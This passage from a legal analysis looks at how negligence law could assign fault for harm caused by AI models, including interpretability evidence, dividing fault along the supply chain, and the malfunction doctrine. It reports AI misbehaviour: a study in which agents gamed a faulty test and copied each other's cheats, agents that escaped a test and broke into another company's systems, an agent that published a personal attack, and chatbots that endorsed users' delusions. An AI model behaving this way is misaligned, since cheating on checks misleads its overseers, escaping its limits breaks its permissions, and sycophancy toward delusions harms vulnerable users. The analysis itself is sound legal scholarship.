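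The error rate is a bigger problem. In OpenAI's study, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from normal ones, but the researchers had used many of the same models to choose the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to human emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Several interpretability methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

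Searching through 2.1 million features can lead to the same mistake. If an expert used a test that wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant features, about 105,000 could pass by chance. Steering would eliminate many of them, but the expert should also try the finished method on new models without knowing which ones are faulty. If the method raised no false alarms on 30 harmless models, the expert could say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below about 10%. The expert would also have to test it on faulty models to find out how many it missed.

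A judge considering acceptance would find that researchers widely use steering but disagree about whether a sparse autoencoder's features are the right units for explaining a model. The expert would do better to say that changing this direction changed the reply than that the model contains a toxic character. The feature's name could also mislead jurors. A judge may exclude evidence under Rule 403 if its risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and might reasonably tell the expert to call the feature "feature 10", its number in OpenAI's list.

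Whether a finding about a model's internals helps a customer prove fault depends on the injury. In OpenAI's study, steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. The finding would therefore help a customer whom the model urged to break the law, but not one who was given the wrong dose of a medicine. The expert would also have to examine the version of the model that the customer used. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether results from studies of planted behaviors apply to behaviors that arise naturally, so those studies provide limited support here.

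A judge would probably admit the testimony if the expert had steered the actual model, used random controls and measured the error rate. The judge should exclude testimony that only reported that a feature with an alarming name was active.

The Soelberg estate is suing in federal court, so these rules apply to its experts. The San Francisco families are suing in California state court, where *People v. Kelly* (1976) usually requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant scientists. Disagreement among interpretability researchers could therefore damage the families' evidence more than the estate's.

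### Proposed Rule 707

Interpretability experts often use AI tools themselves, such as models that label features or describe activations. Rule 702 already requires an expert to show that any AI tool behind the testimony is reliable, as Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains in summarizing work by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. The rules are less clear when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert.

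Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap by applying Rule 702's reliability standards to the AI output itself. According to the law firm Proskauer, the federal advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, and the public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was no problem to solve yet. In testimony included in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026), one witness reported searching for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and finding none.

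In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman, who chairs it, reports that members preferred a redraft that covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee planned to discuss the draft further at an October symposium. Even before then, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports, the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

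If courts ever adopt the redraft, it could affect claimants who rely on a developer's own monitoring. Suppose a monitor reads a chatbot's activations and flags a reply as deceptive, and the developer does nothing. To use the flag as proof that the model was deceiving its user, a claimant would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the monitor works. But a claimant who uses it only to prove that the developer was warned could argue that the rule does not apply, because the flag is then evidence of what the developer knew, whether or not the monitor was right.

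## Dividing fault among developer, fine-tuner and deployer

OpenAI is both developer and deployer in the Adams case, so the heirs can look for a careless decision mostly inside one company. Other claimants will face a chain of companies. In the earlier example, a software firm trains a developer's model on counseling transcripts and licenses the result to a university. If the chatbot agrees with a student's false belief that the dining hall is poisoning her, and she stops eating until she needs hospital treatment, she can sue the developer, the software firm (the fine-tuner) and the university (the deployer). Each will probably blame the other two.

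| Role | Decisions it controls | Evidence it holds | Careless acts open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original training data, reward signals, safety tests, release, terms of access | Training records, saved versions, test results, reports from other customers | Releasing a model after a serious failed test; hiding a known weakness from customers |
| Fine-tuner | New data, length of the extra training, whether to repeat safety tests | Its dataset and settings, test results before and after | Using unscreened data; selling a counseling product without testing it on people in distress |
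| Deployer | Purpose, users, system prompt, memory, tools, human oversight | Logs, complaints, old system prompts, staff messages | Offering the model to people it does not suit; ignoring complaints; letting it act without review |

A deployer can be careless even if it knows nothing about training. Yao describes a February 2026 report by a software maintainer who said an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it write blog posts and did not review this one before it appeared. The maintainer could criticize the operator for this without knowing why the model wrote the attack.

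*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) compares a company that uses an AI agent to an employer. An employer can be liable for negligent selection if it hires someone without reasonable checks, and for negligent supervision if it then fails to monitor them. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because those claims usually require the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which a model cannot do. The student can instead bring an ordinary negligence claim that the university chose an unsuitable chatbot or failed to monitor it.

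### What the failure rates show

Suppose an expert tests three versions of the model on the same 10,000 conversations, in which a simulated student describes a delusion. The original endorses the delusion in 0.1% of conversations, the fine-tuned version in 2%, and the version with the university's system prompt and memory feature in 5%.

Honest experts could give a jury very different divisions of the 5% from the same tests, because the result depends on the order in which they add the fine-tuning and the university's choices. Adding the fine-tuning first gives the developer 0.1 percentage points, the fine-tuner 1.9 and the university 3. Suppose an expert also tests the original model with the university's prompt and memory but without the fine-tuning, and the rate is only 0.3%. The university's choices then add 0.2 points to the original model but 3 points to the fine-tuned one, while fine-tuning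 adds 1.9 points without the university's choices and 4.7 points with them. Averaging the two orders gives the fine-tuner 3.3 points and the university 1.6, which nearly reverses the first result.

Factual causation does not require such a division. The student has to show that her injury probably would not have happened without each defendant's conduct, so the expert can remove one company's changes at a time:

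Fine-tuning: (5% − 0.3%) / 5% = 94%

Deployment: (5% − 2%) / 5% = 60%

If her conversation resembled the tests, and the changes caused harmful replies without preventing any, both figures meet the more-likely-than-not standard. The figures add up to more than 100% because many harmful replies needed both changes.

The calculation still overstates the student's case, because it compares each company's conduct with doing nothing. A careful fine-tuner might have trained the model on better-chosen transcripts. If that would have left the deployed chatbot with a 3% rate, the carelessness accounts for only two of every five harmful replies, and she could not prove causation from the rates alone.

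The developer's original model had a failure rate of 0.1%, which accounts for at most one in 50 harmful replies, unless a weakness in that model made the later changes more dangerous. This rate is also the hardest to measure, because ten failures in 10,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

The jury cannot tell from these figures who was careless. The fine-tuner may have multiplied the failure rate by 20, but it was not negligent and owes nothing if it screened its data and ran every test a reasonable firm would run. The developer may deserve more blame than its 0.1% suggests if it knew that training on counseling transcripts made its model agree with delusions and did not tell its customers.

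### From percentages to payments

Under comparative fault, the Third Restatement of Torts tells jurors to set each party's percentage by considering how risky the party's conduct was, what the party knew about the danger, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. The failure rates in the expert's evidence help mainly with judging the connection to the harm.

Suppose the jury sets the student's damages at $1 million and assigns 10% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the fine-tuner and 40% to the university. If all three can pay, the developer ends up paying $100,000, the fine-tuner $500,000 and the university $400,000. But the fine-tuner may be a small, uninsured firm that has gone bankrupt.

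States differ on who bears that loss. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the student loses the fine-tuner's half. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any liable defendant, which can then seek contributions from the others. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for other losses, such as pain. Suppose $400,000 of the student's damages are economic, and the two solvent defendants cover the fine-tuner's $200,000 share of that amount in proportion to their own fault. She then recovers all of her economic damages but still loses the fine-tuner's half of the rest.

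| Rule | Developer pays | University pays | Student receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $140,000 | $560,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the university cannot pay either, the developer owes $460,000 in California and the full $1 million under joint and several liability, even though the jury assigned it only 10% of the fault. Claimants therefore have reason to look for carelessness by the richest company in the chain, and that company has reason to contest even a small percentage of fault. Florida generally uses several liability, so the *Benavides* verdict made Tesla responsible for only its 33% share of the compensatory damages.

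The jury can also assign fault to the student. If she ignored clear warnings and was found 20% at fault, California would reduce her award by 20%. Some states would give her nothing if her share was half or more. Under AB 316, the companies can blame her or each other, but they can't defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

### A weakness only the developer could find

Suppose the counseling transcripts looked harmless because they showed therapists listening patiently and repeating clients' concerns back to them, and the fine-tuner had screened out anything alarming. But the developer's original reward signals had taught the model to agree with users, and later safety training had only mostly suppressed the habit. Fine-tuning on the transcripts brought it back. The fine-tuner worked through an API and could not see the reward signals, the model's activations or its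 earlier versions.

An expert can test this explanation by training several comparable models on the same transcripts. If this model's failure rate rises to 2% while the others stay near 0.1%, the original model probably had an unusual weakness. If all the models get much worse, the transcripts are a better explanation.

If the weakness was in the original model, the developer could argue that its product was safe until somebody else changed it. This argument is weak if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because it should expect customers to train the model on ordinary conversations. The student would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have tried some sample fine-tuning runs before selling the service, and that those runs would have revealed the problem. The first point is easier to prove for services sold after February 2025, because research on emergent misalignment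 had been published by then. A developer that tried sensible runs and found nothing may not have been careless.

The fine-tuner may still be at fault, because it could have found the behavior even though it could not have found the weakness. A model that fails in 2% of conversations has about a 98% chance of failing at least once in 200 independent tests. A firm that sells a counseling chatbot without testing it on a simulated client with delusions would struggle to defend that omission. Fault is hardest to allocate when the behavior appears only in circumstances that the fine-tuner had no reason to test. Only the developer could then reasonably have prevented the injury, and the student recovers nothing in negligence unless the developer was careless.

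### What deployers can notice

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, the law professor Andrew Selbst (2020) doubts that users can easily protect others from AI errors, because people often use AI to find patterns they cannot see themselves. A doctor who could reliably tell when a model had misread a scan would have much less need for the model. She loses most of the benefit if she repeats all of the model's work, but if she relies on it, she cannot foresee which reading will be wrong. It is therefore hard to say what she should have done differently for a particular patient.

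Selbst also discusses the Arizona prosecution of the backup driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Backup drivers are expected to watch the road, but people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly all the driving. According to VentureBeat, Selbst concludes that AI strains existing negligence law and that regulators need to intervene.

Selbst's argument protects an individual doctor better than it protects a hospital. The hospital can compare 1,000 of the model's readings with the patients' eventual diagnoses and discover that the model often misses a certain kind of tumor, without having to recognize each error as it happens. Similarly, the university could read a sample of its chatbot's conversations, with suitable privacy protections, and notice that the chatbot was agreeing with delusions.

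Some errors are visible without any such study, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36. The airline then refused a refund because a page on its website, which the chatbot had linked to, said that the policy did not cover completed travel.

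The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. This claim can cover purely financial losses, which ordinary negligence often does not. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

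The decision offers little guidance on learned behavior, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot might have been repeating an outdated script. The tribunal also did not identify what the airline should have done, whereas the court in *Walters* required the claimant to do so. The tribunal came close to treating the false answer as proof of carelessness. That was easier to justify here than for a general-purpose chatbot, because the airline wrote the policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers to a few common questions against it.

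Air Canada's failure to produce evidence also hurt its case when the tribunal calculated damages. Moffatt recalled an employee quoting a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The airline offered no other figure, so the tribunal inferred that the airline's evidence would not have helped it. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. Business Law Today cautions that this was not a court decision, and courts do not have to follow it.

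### *Mobley v. Workday*

A company that sells software to deployers may argue that only its customers made the decisions that hurt people. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, tests that argument under discrimination law. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection allegedly arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

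Federal discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, meaning people or companies that act on an employer's behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for the Northern District of California held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. Lin treated software that did this job the same as a person reading résumés. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program does not take part in deciding whom to hire.

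Lin also considered a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, there might be no one liable for intentional discrimination. A negligence case could leave a similar gap if a court excused the deployer for being unable to see the problem and the developer for not being the one using the model.

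The ruling's reasoning would help a claimant answer a developer that describes itself as only a software supplier. But the ruling does not establish that Workday discriminated, because Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. It also does not directly apply to negligence, because a disparate impact claim, which alleges that a practice disadvantages a protected group, does not require proof of carelessness.

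In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let nationwide claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026).

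More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse to certify the broader classes the claimants want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday's filings show how a vendor can use divided control as a defense. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says that for most of the people who joined the lawsuit, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Applicants cannot tell which features an employer used, so the claimants need configuration records and logs from Workday or its customers.

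Bot Mutiny also reports Workday's argument that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no answer. A useful comparison would measure whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones when a feature was on, but Workday says the data from discovery does not include applicants' ages.

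### Cheating that spreads between agents

A deployer can also make a model misbehave without changing its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests used to check their code was faulty and rejected correct code. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated anyway.

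Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' work. Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the code, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The weights were identical. The agents probably learned the tendency to copy in training, but they picked up the particular cheat after release.

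Suppose a hospital's contractor uses a team of AI agents to write software that calculates drug doses. One agent writes code that produces the answer a faulty test expects, other agents copy the method, and a patient receives the wrong dose. Comparing saved versions of the model would reveal nothing, and the developer could truthfully say that its model rarely cheated in tests. The claimant would need the contractor's shared record to find out how the problem spread.

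Several of the results concern things that a deployer controls, such as whether the instructions say that code passing the visible tests will be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated. When agents worked in teams without the sentence and the shared record was still empty, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw the rejected work still cheated. Warnings worked better, at least when no one had labeled the cheat as accepted. One cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after an honest agent warned them about the faulty test, and to two after a second warning. A contractor that reads these results should remove bad code from the shared record instead of just marking it as rejected.

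The developer's choices matter too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A claimant could use that result as evidence that another developer could have trained its model to resist copying the cheat, or that the contractor should have chosen a different model. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks. Cheating spread on the first problem in networks of 256 agents, but none of the 3,055 agents that attempted a second problem cheated. The study gives companies a reason to test agents in teams, but it does not show how often cheating will spread in ordinary work.

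### When a modifier takes on the maker's duties

An American fine-tuner owes reasonable care for its own changes, however small. European law sometimes goes further and gives a company that modifies a product the same legal responsibilities as the original maker.

The EU's new product liability directive, which creates strict liability, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer under the directive. EU or national safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. If they set no threshold, the definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose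 or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk.

In the student's case, fine-tuning increased the risk from 0.1% to 2%. If the developer had never considered counseling, the fine-tuner probably meets both requirements. But if the developer had foreseen in its risk assessment that customers would turn the model into a counselor, the fine-tuner could argue that its change was not substantial. Under the directive, the fine-tuner might still count as a manufacturer if it put its own name or trademark on the product, as DataGuidance explains. Continued learning after release can also substantially modify a model, and the law then treats the modified product as newly released.

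The EU AI Act uses a different test to decide who must document a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

Few fine-tuners will approach that threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion words and parts of words, a fine-tuner that adjusted all the weights would need about 5 trillion to reach a third of the developer's compute. A few thousand counseling transcripts might contain 10 million, or 1/500,000 of that amount. Yet the experiments on emergent misalignment show that small datasets can change a model's behavior drastically.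 The threshold identifies companies that do a lot of training, so a court should not treat falling below it as evidence that a modification was safe.

### Contracts that shift the cost

Companies can agree in advance, by contract, who will pay for a lawsuit. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's legal costs or damages. A limitation clause caps what one company can recover from the other. Gabison and Xian favor such contracts because developers cannot anticipate every use of their models, but they add that courts and legislators must first make clear who is liable.

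An indemnity between companies does not reduce what an injured outsider can claim. Under California's rule in the earlier example, the university pays the student $560,000 and the developer pays her $140,000. If the university had promised to indemnify the developer, it would also have to reimburse the developer's $140,000. If the developer had promised to indemnify the university but capped its liability at one year's fees of $50,000, the university would recover only $50,000. The student receives $700,000 in every case, as long as the companies can pay.

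These contracts can leave most of the cost with a company that had little chance to prevent the injury. The law firm Baker Botts notes that AB 316 applies to deployers even if they knew little about how the model worked. The firm suggests that deployers check what documentation and indemnities their suppliers provide. A university could also require the developer to preserve model versions and supply test results after an injury, which might be worth more than a capped indemnity.

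Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that contractual limits on liability distance the makers of AI products from the harm they cause and make victims less likely to recover damages. The effect is most direct when the victim has a contract with the company. A student who accepted the chatbot's terms of service may have agreed to limit her claims, though courts do not enforce every such clause. But terms that Suzanne Adams's son accepted could not waive her rights.

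The contract may also help show who was at fault. If the developer told the fine-tuner in writing that it had not tested the model for mental health counseling, the fine-tuner can hardly claim to have relied on the developer's tests. A vague statement that the model may make mistakes would do much less to shift the blame.

### Open-weight models

Suppose the developer had published the model's weights for anyone to download, and the university ran the fine-tuned model on its own computers. The developer would have no logs of the student's conversations and might not know that the university was using the model. It could not have noticed the problem or withdrawn the model, so a claim that it monitored carelessly would probably fail. The student could instead challenge the developer's decision to publish the weights, since a developer that cannot recall a model has more reason to test it thoroughly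 before release.

The student's expert can still gather some evidence if the developer's logs are missing. The expert can download the original model and measure its 0.1% failure rate without a court order. The expert can also add the university's system prompt, fine-tune the model on the counseling transcripts and look at its activations. If the university kept its model files, the expert can compare them with the published weights to see whether anyone changed the weights.

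The expert still needs the fine-tuned weights and the university's logs to find out what happened to the student. A small fine-tuner may have overwritten the weights with a newer version, and the university may have kept no conversations. The expert could then prove how the public model behaves but not how the student's chatbot behaved, and might be unable to separate the fine-tuner's contribution from the university's. The student should therefore send preservation requests to the fine-tuner and the university first, even if the developer is the only company that could pay the whole award.

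## Inferring carelessness from the behavior itself

When the records are gone, or the claimant cannot afford experts to interpret them, the model's behavior may be the only solid evidence. That can be enough to prove fault. Under the rule of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from certain accidents because they rarely happen without it.

The rule goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's window onto a man walking past. The man could not say who had let it fall, but the court held that barrels do not ordinarily fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless, so the merchant had to explain the accident. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) applies the same reasoning to robots and quotes the torts scholar William Prosser's view that a jury can infer negligence even when an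 accident is "more or less a mystery". A claimant who can prove fault from the circumstances does not have to find a faulty line of code.

### Exclusive control and the kind of accident

The traditional form of the rule applies when something under the defendant's exclusive control caused the injury. Ramakrishnan doubts that this helps much with AI models, because control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones. A developer that hosts its own model fully controls the weights whether or not it tested them. Publishing the weights gives up that control, but may itself have been the careless act.

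Exclusive control is also hard to prove against a chain of companies. In the earlier example of the student who stopped eating, the developer, the fine-tuner and the university each controlled part of the chatbot, so each could deny exclusive control. Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court let him use the rule against all the doctors and nurses who had handled him while he was unconscious. But those people had all looked after the same patient in one hospital, and a judge might not extend the decision to companies linked only by a software license.

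California's standard instruction still tells jurors to consider control. The claimant must prove that the harm would not ordinarily have happened without negligence, that something only the defendant controlled caused it, and that the claimant's own voluntary actions did not contribute. Adams's heirs could probably satisfy the last requirement, since her son, not Adams, was using ChatGPT. Adam Raine's parents would find it harder, because their son wrote half of the conversation. In both cases, OpenAI would argue that it did not have sole control because users' messages shape the replies.

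The Third Restatement drops the control requirement. It lets a court infer negligence when the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because a class of actors, such as AI developers, was negligent, and the defendant belongs to that class. This rule fits AI models better, but a judge applying it must know what ordinarily leads a chatbot to encourage a suicide, and people have only a few years' experience with chatbots, compared with centuries of experience with falling barrels.

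### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes that if a claimant proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even if the claimant offers no expert testimony or other evidence of breach. The idea comes from product liability, where many states accept an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect.

Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine. One covers behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person had done it. Another covers behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. A third covers behavior that departs from what the developer specifically intended, or would have been negligent not to intend. Courts could also leave the term undefined for a while, as they did with "defect" in the early years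 of product liability.

The choice of definition matters in the Adams case. Ramakrishnan thinks either of the first two definitions would cover a chatbot that validates a user's plainly delusional belief that a relative means to kill him. The first seems doubtful, because a friend who foolishly agreed with Soelberg would probably have committed no crime or intentional tort. Those generally depend on what the person knew or intended, and a court would have to decide what to substitute for a model's intentions. The second fits easily, since people don't expect a chatbot to tell a disturbed man that his mother is plotting against him. The third probably fits too, because OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy.

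Ordinary mistakes would not be enough to infer carelessness. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is not a crime, and a doctor who uses the model expects some errors. Mark Walters's case is less clear, because OpenAI's warnings weaken any expectation that ChatGPT is accurate. If a judge had called ChatGPT's invented accusation against him a malfunction, his failure to propose a better procedure might not have defeated his claim, but he would still have lost on the other grounds.

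In its milder form, the doctrine satisfies only the claimant's burden of production. The developer can answer with test results and witnesses, and the jury may believe them. In the stronger form, the judge also shifts the burden of persuasion by telling jurors to find for the claimant unless the developer proves that it probably took reasonable care. California's version of res ipsa loquitur falls between the two. Under the state's Evidence Code, jurors must presume negligence if the defendant offers no evidence of care. If the defendant does offer such evidence, the claimant must prove negligence in the usual way.

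| Rule | If the developer offers no evidence of care | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Developer wins | Developer wins |
| Malfunction doctrine, milder form | Jury may decide either way | Developer wins |
| California's res ipsa loquitur | Claimant wins | Developer wins |
| Malfunction doctrine, stronger form | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |

The middle column covers cases where the claimant's only evidence of carelessness is the malfunction. Under all four rules, the claimant must still prove causation and damage.

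### Why make the claim easier to prove

In Ramakrishnan's view, when a model behaves that badly, its developer has usually been careless somewhere, and the claimant could probably prove it without this inference, using evidence found in discovery. An early sign that such suits can succeed is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit over her son's suicide. The problem is that a claimant who faces years of expense looking for evidence, with no certainty of success, may accept a smaller settlement or never sue.

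Experts account for much of that cost, and few of them are independent. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the outside groups that test models and make up much of their staff. Ramakrishnan supposes that many still own shares in their old companies, and they have friends there. Their groups also rely on developers for voluntary access to models, so an expert who testified against a developer might put their group's work at risk. Academics face similar pressure. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has written that researchers can refuse industry money but still cannot "chart a truly independent research direction", because their success depends on acceptance by a community that industry influences.

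The malfunction doctrine solves only part of this problem. It lets a claimant without an expert reach the jury, but the developer will then call experts. A claimant relying on the milder form could easily lose as Walters did, by failing to answer the developer's expert. Such a claimant may need an expert anyway to prove causation.

Ramakrishnan wants the doctrine to apply in negligence law partly because product liability may not cover a model that nobody has sold. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, no customer was using them. The incident would still count as a malfunction under the first definition, because a person who did the same would have committed a crime.

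The torts scholar William Powers proposed a similar rule in 1991. He wanted to abolish strict product liability and let juries infer negligence when a product departed from its maker's own specifications. Ramakrishnan finds the rule elegant but unsuitable for models, because Powers designed it for manufacturing defects, such as one badly assembled bicycle among a thousand good ones, and a model's flaw is usually in every copy.

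### Testing the inference with Bayes' rule

The doctrine depends on the factual claim that a grave malfunction is a "powerful (if not conclusive)" sign of negligence. Ramakrishnan reasons that the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that malfunctions. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the inference of negligence depends on how often that happens.

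Suppose that 20% of releases are careless, and that a grave malfunction follows 10% of careless releases and 1% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 200 are careless, and 20 of those malfunction. The other 800 are careful, and eight of those malfunction. Careless releases therefore account for 20 of the 28 malfunctions:

(20% × 10%) / (20% × 10% + 80% × 1%) ≈ 71%

Now suppose that a grave malfunction follows 8% of careful releases. Careful developers then produce 64 malfunctions and careless ones still produce 20, so the probability that the developer was careless is 20 out of 84, or about 24%. That is barely higher than the 20% the jury could have assumed before hearing about the malfunction. A jury that found the developer careless on this evidence alone would probably be wrong.

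If 20% of releases are careless, the inference is more likely right than wrong only if careful releases malfunction less than 2.5% of the time. The inference is also weaker when carelessness is rarer. If only 5% of releases were careless, the 71% in the first example would fall to about 34%.

Nobody knows the real figures, but the calculation shows what the parties should argue about. A developer should look for competitors that tested thoroughly and suffered the same failure. Without proof of thorough testing, the competitors' failures are weaker evidence, because the whole industry may have skipped the same precaution, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. The claimant should look for precautions that work. If a cheap test reliably catches models that encourage suicide, careful developers will seldom release such a model. The inference fails completely for the emergent behavior that worries Weil, because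 if no precaution would have helped, careful and careless developers suffer the malfunction equally often.

A model with hundreds of millions of users may be almost certain to malfunction gravely for somebody, even if it was released very carefully. If every release of such a model does so at least once, learning that this one did leaves the probability of carelessness at 20%. The frequency of the malfunction is better evidence, but the claimant still needs an expert to measure it. A careful developer would probably have noticed the problem if the expert replays the harmful conversation and gets a similar reply 14% of the time, but not if it takes a million attempts to get one.

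The stronger form of the doctrine is riskier when careful developers often have malfunctions. Suppose every careless developer loses under it, and a quarter of the careful ones lose because they cannot prove their care. Then two of the 22 losing developers in the first example were careful, compared with 16 of the 36 in the second. A court should therefore hesitate to shift the burden of persuasion unless it is confident that careful developers rarely have such failures.

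### Strict liability under another name

A developer could object that the doctrine amounts to strict liability. A jury that has just read a chatbot's encouragement to a suicidal teenager may pay little attention to evidence about testing. If the developer expects to lose whenever its model malfunctions, the right to prove that it took care is worth little. Ramakrishnan concedes that the doctrine would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice and leave developers only a "meaningful (albeit small) chance" of escaping liability.

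Ramakrishnan replies that the doctrine covers only behavior that usually results from negligence, so most of the developers it affects would be liable anyway. Negligence and strict liability also overlap in court decisions about product design. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski studied the cases that courts cite for the consumer expectations test, arguably the only truly strict test for a badly designed product, and found that in most of them a jury could have inferred negligence from the accident.

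The difference matters when a developer can prove that it was careful, like the one in the earlier example that ran every known test for sycophancy. That developer might still have to pay under strict liability, but it should win under either form of the malfunction doctrine, provided that releasing the model was reasonable. The objection has more force for a careful developer with poor records, which could lose under the stronger form because it cannot prove what it did. Courts therefore have good reason to start with the milder form, though even that would give claimants less incentive to uncover a developer's internal decisions.

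### The EU's abandoned directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would mostly have left claimants to prove breach and helped them prove causation, the reverse of what Ramakrishnan proposes.

Under Article 4, a court would presume that the defendant's fault had influenced the system's output if this was reasonably likely. The claimant first had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage, and that the output had caused the damage. The defendant could try to rebut the presumption. For example, a company that let a system operate outside its proper limits might face the presumption if the damage occurred outside those limits, but a company that only failed to file a document with a regulator would not.

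Under such a rule, the Adams heirs would still have had to prove that OpenAI was careless, perhaps by failing to test for sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's replies led Soelberg to kill. They might not have had to prove that a test would have prevented the replies. But a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so the presumption would probably have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult to prove the link between the carelessness and the replies. For high-risk systems, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise.

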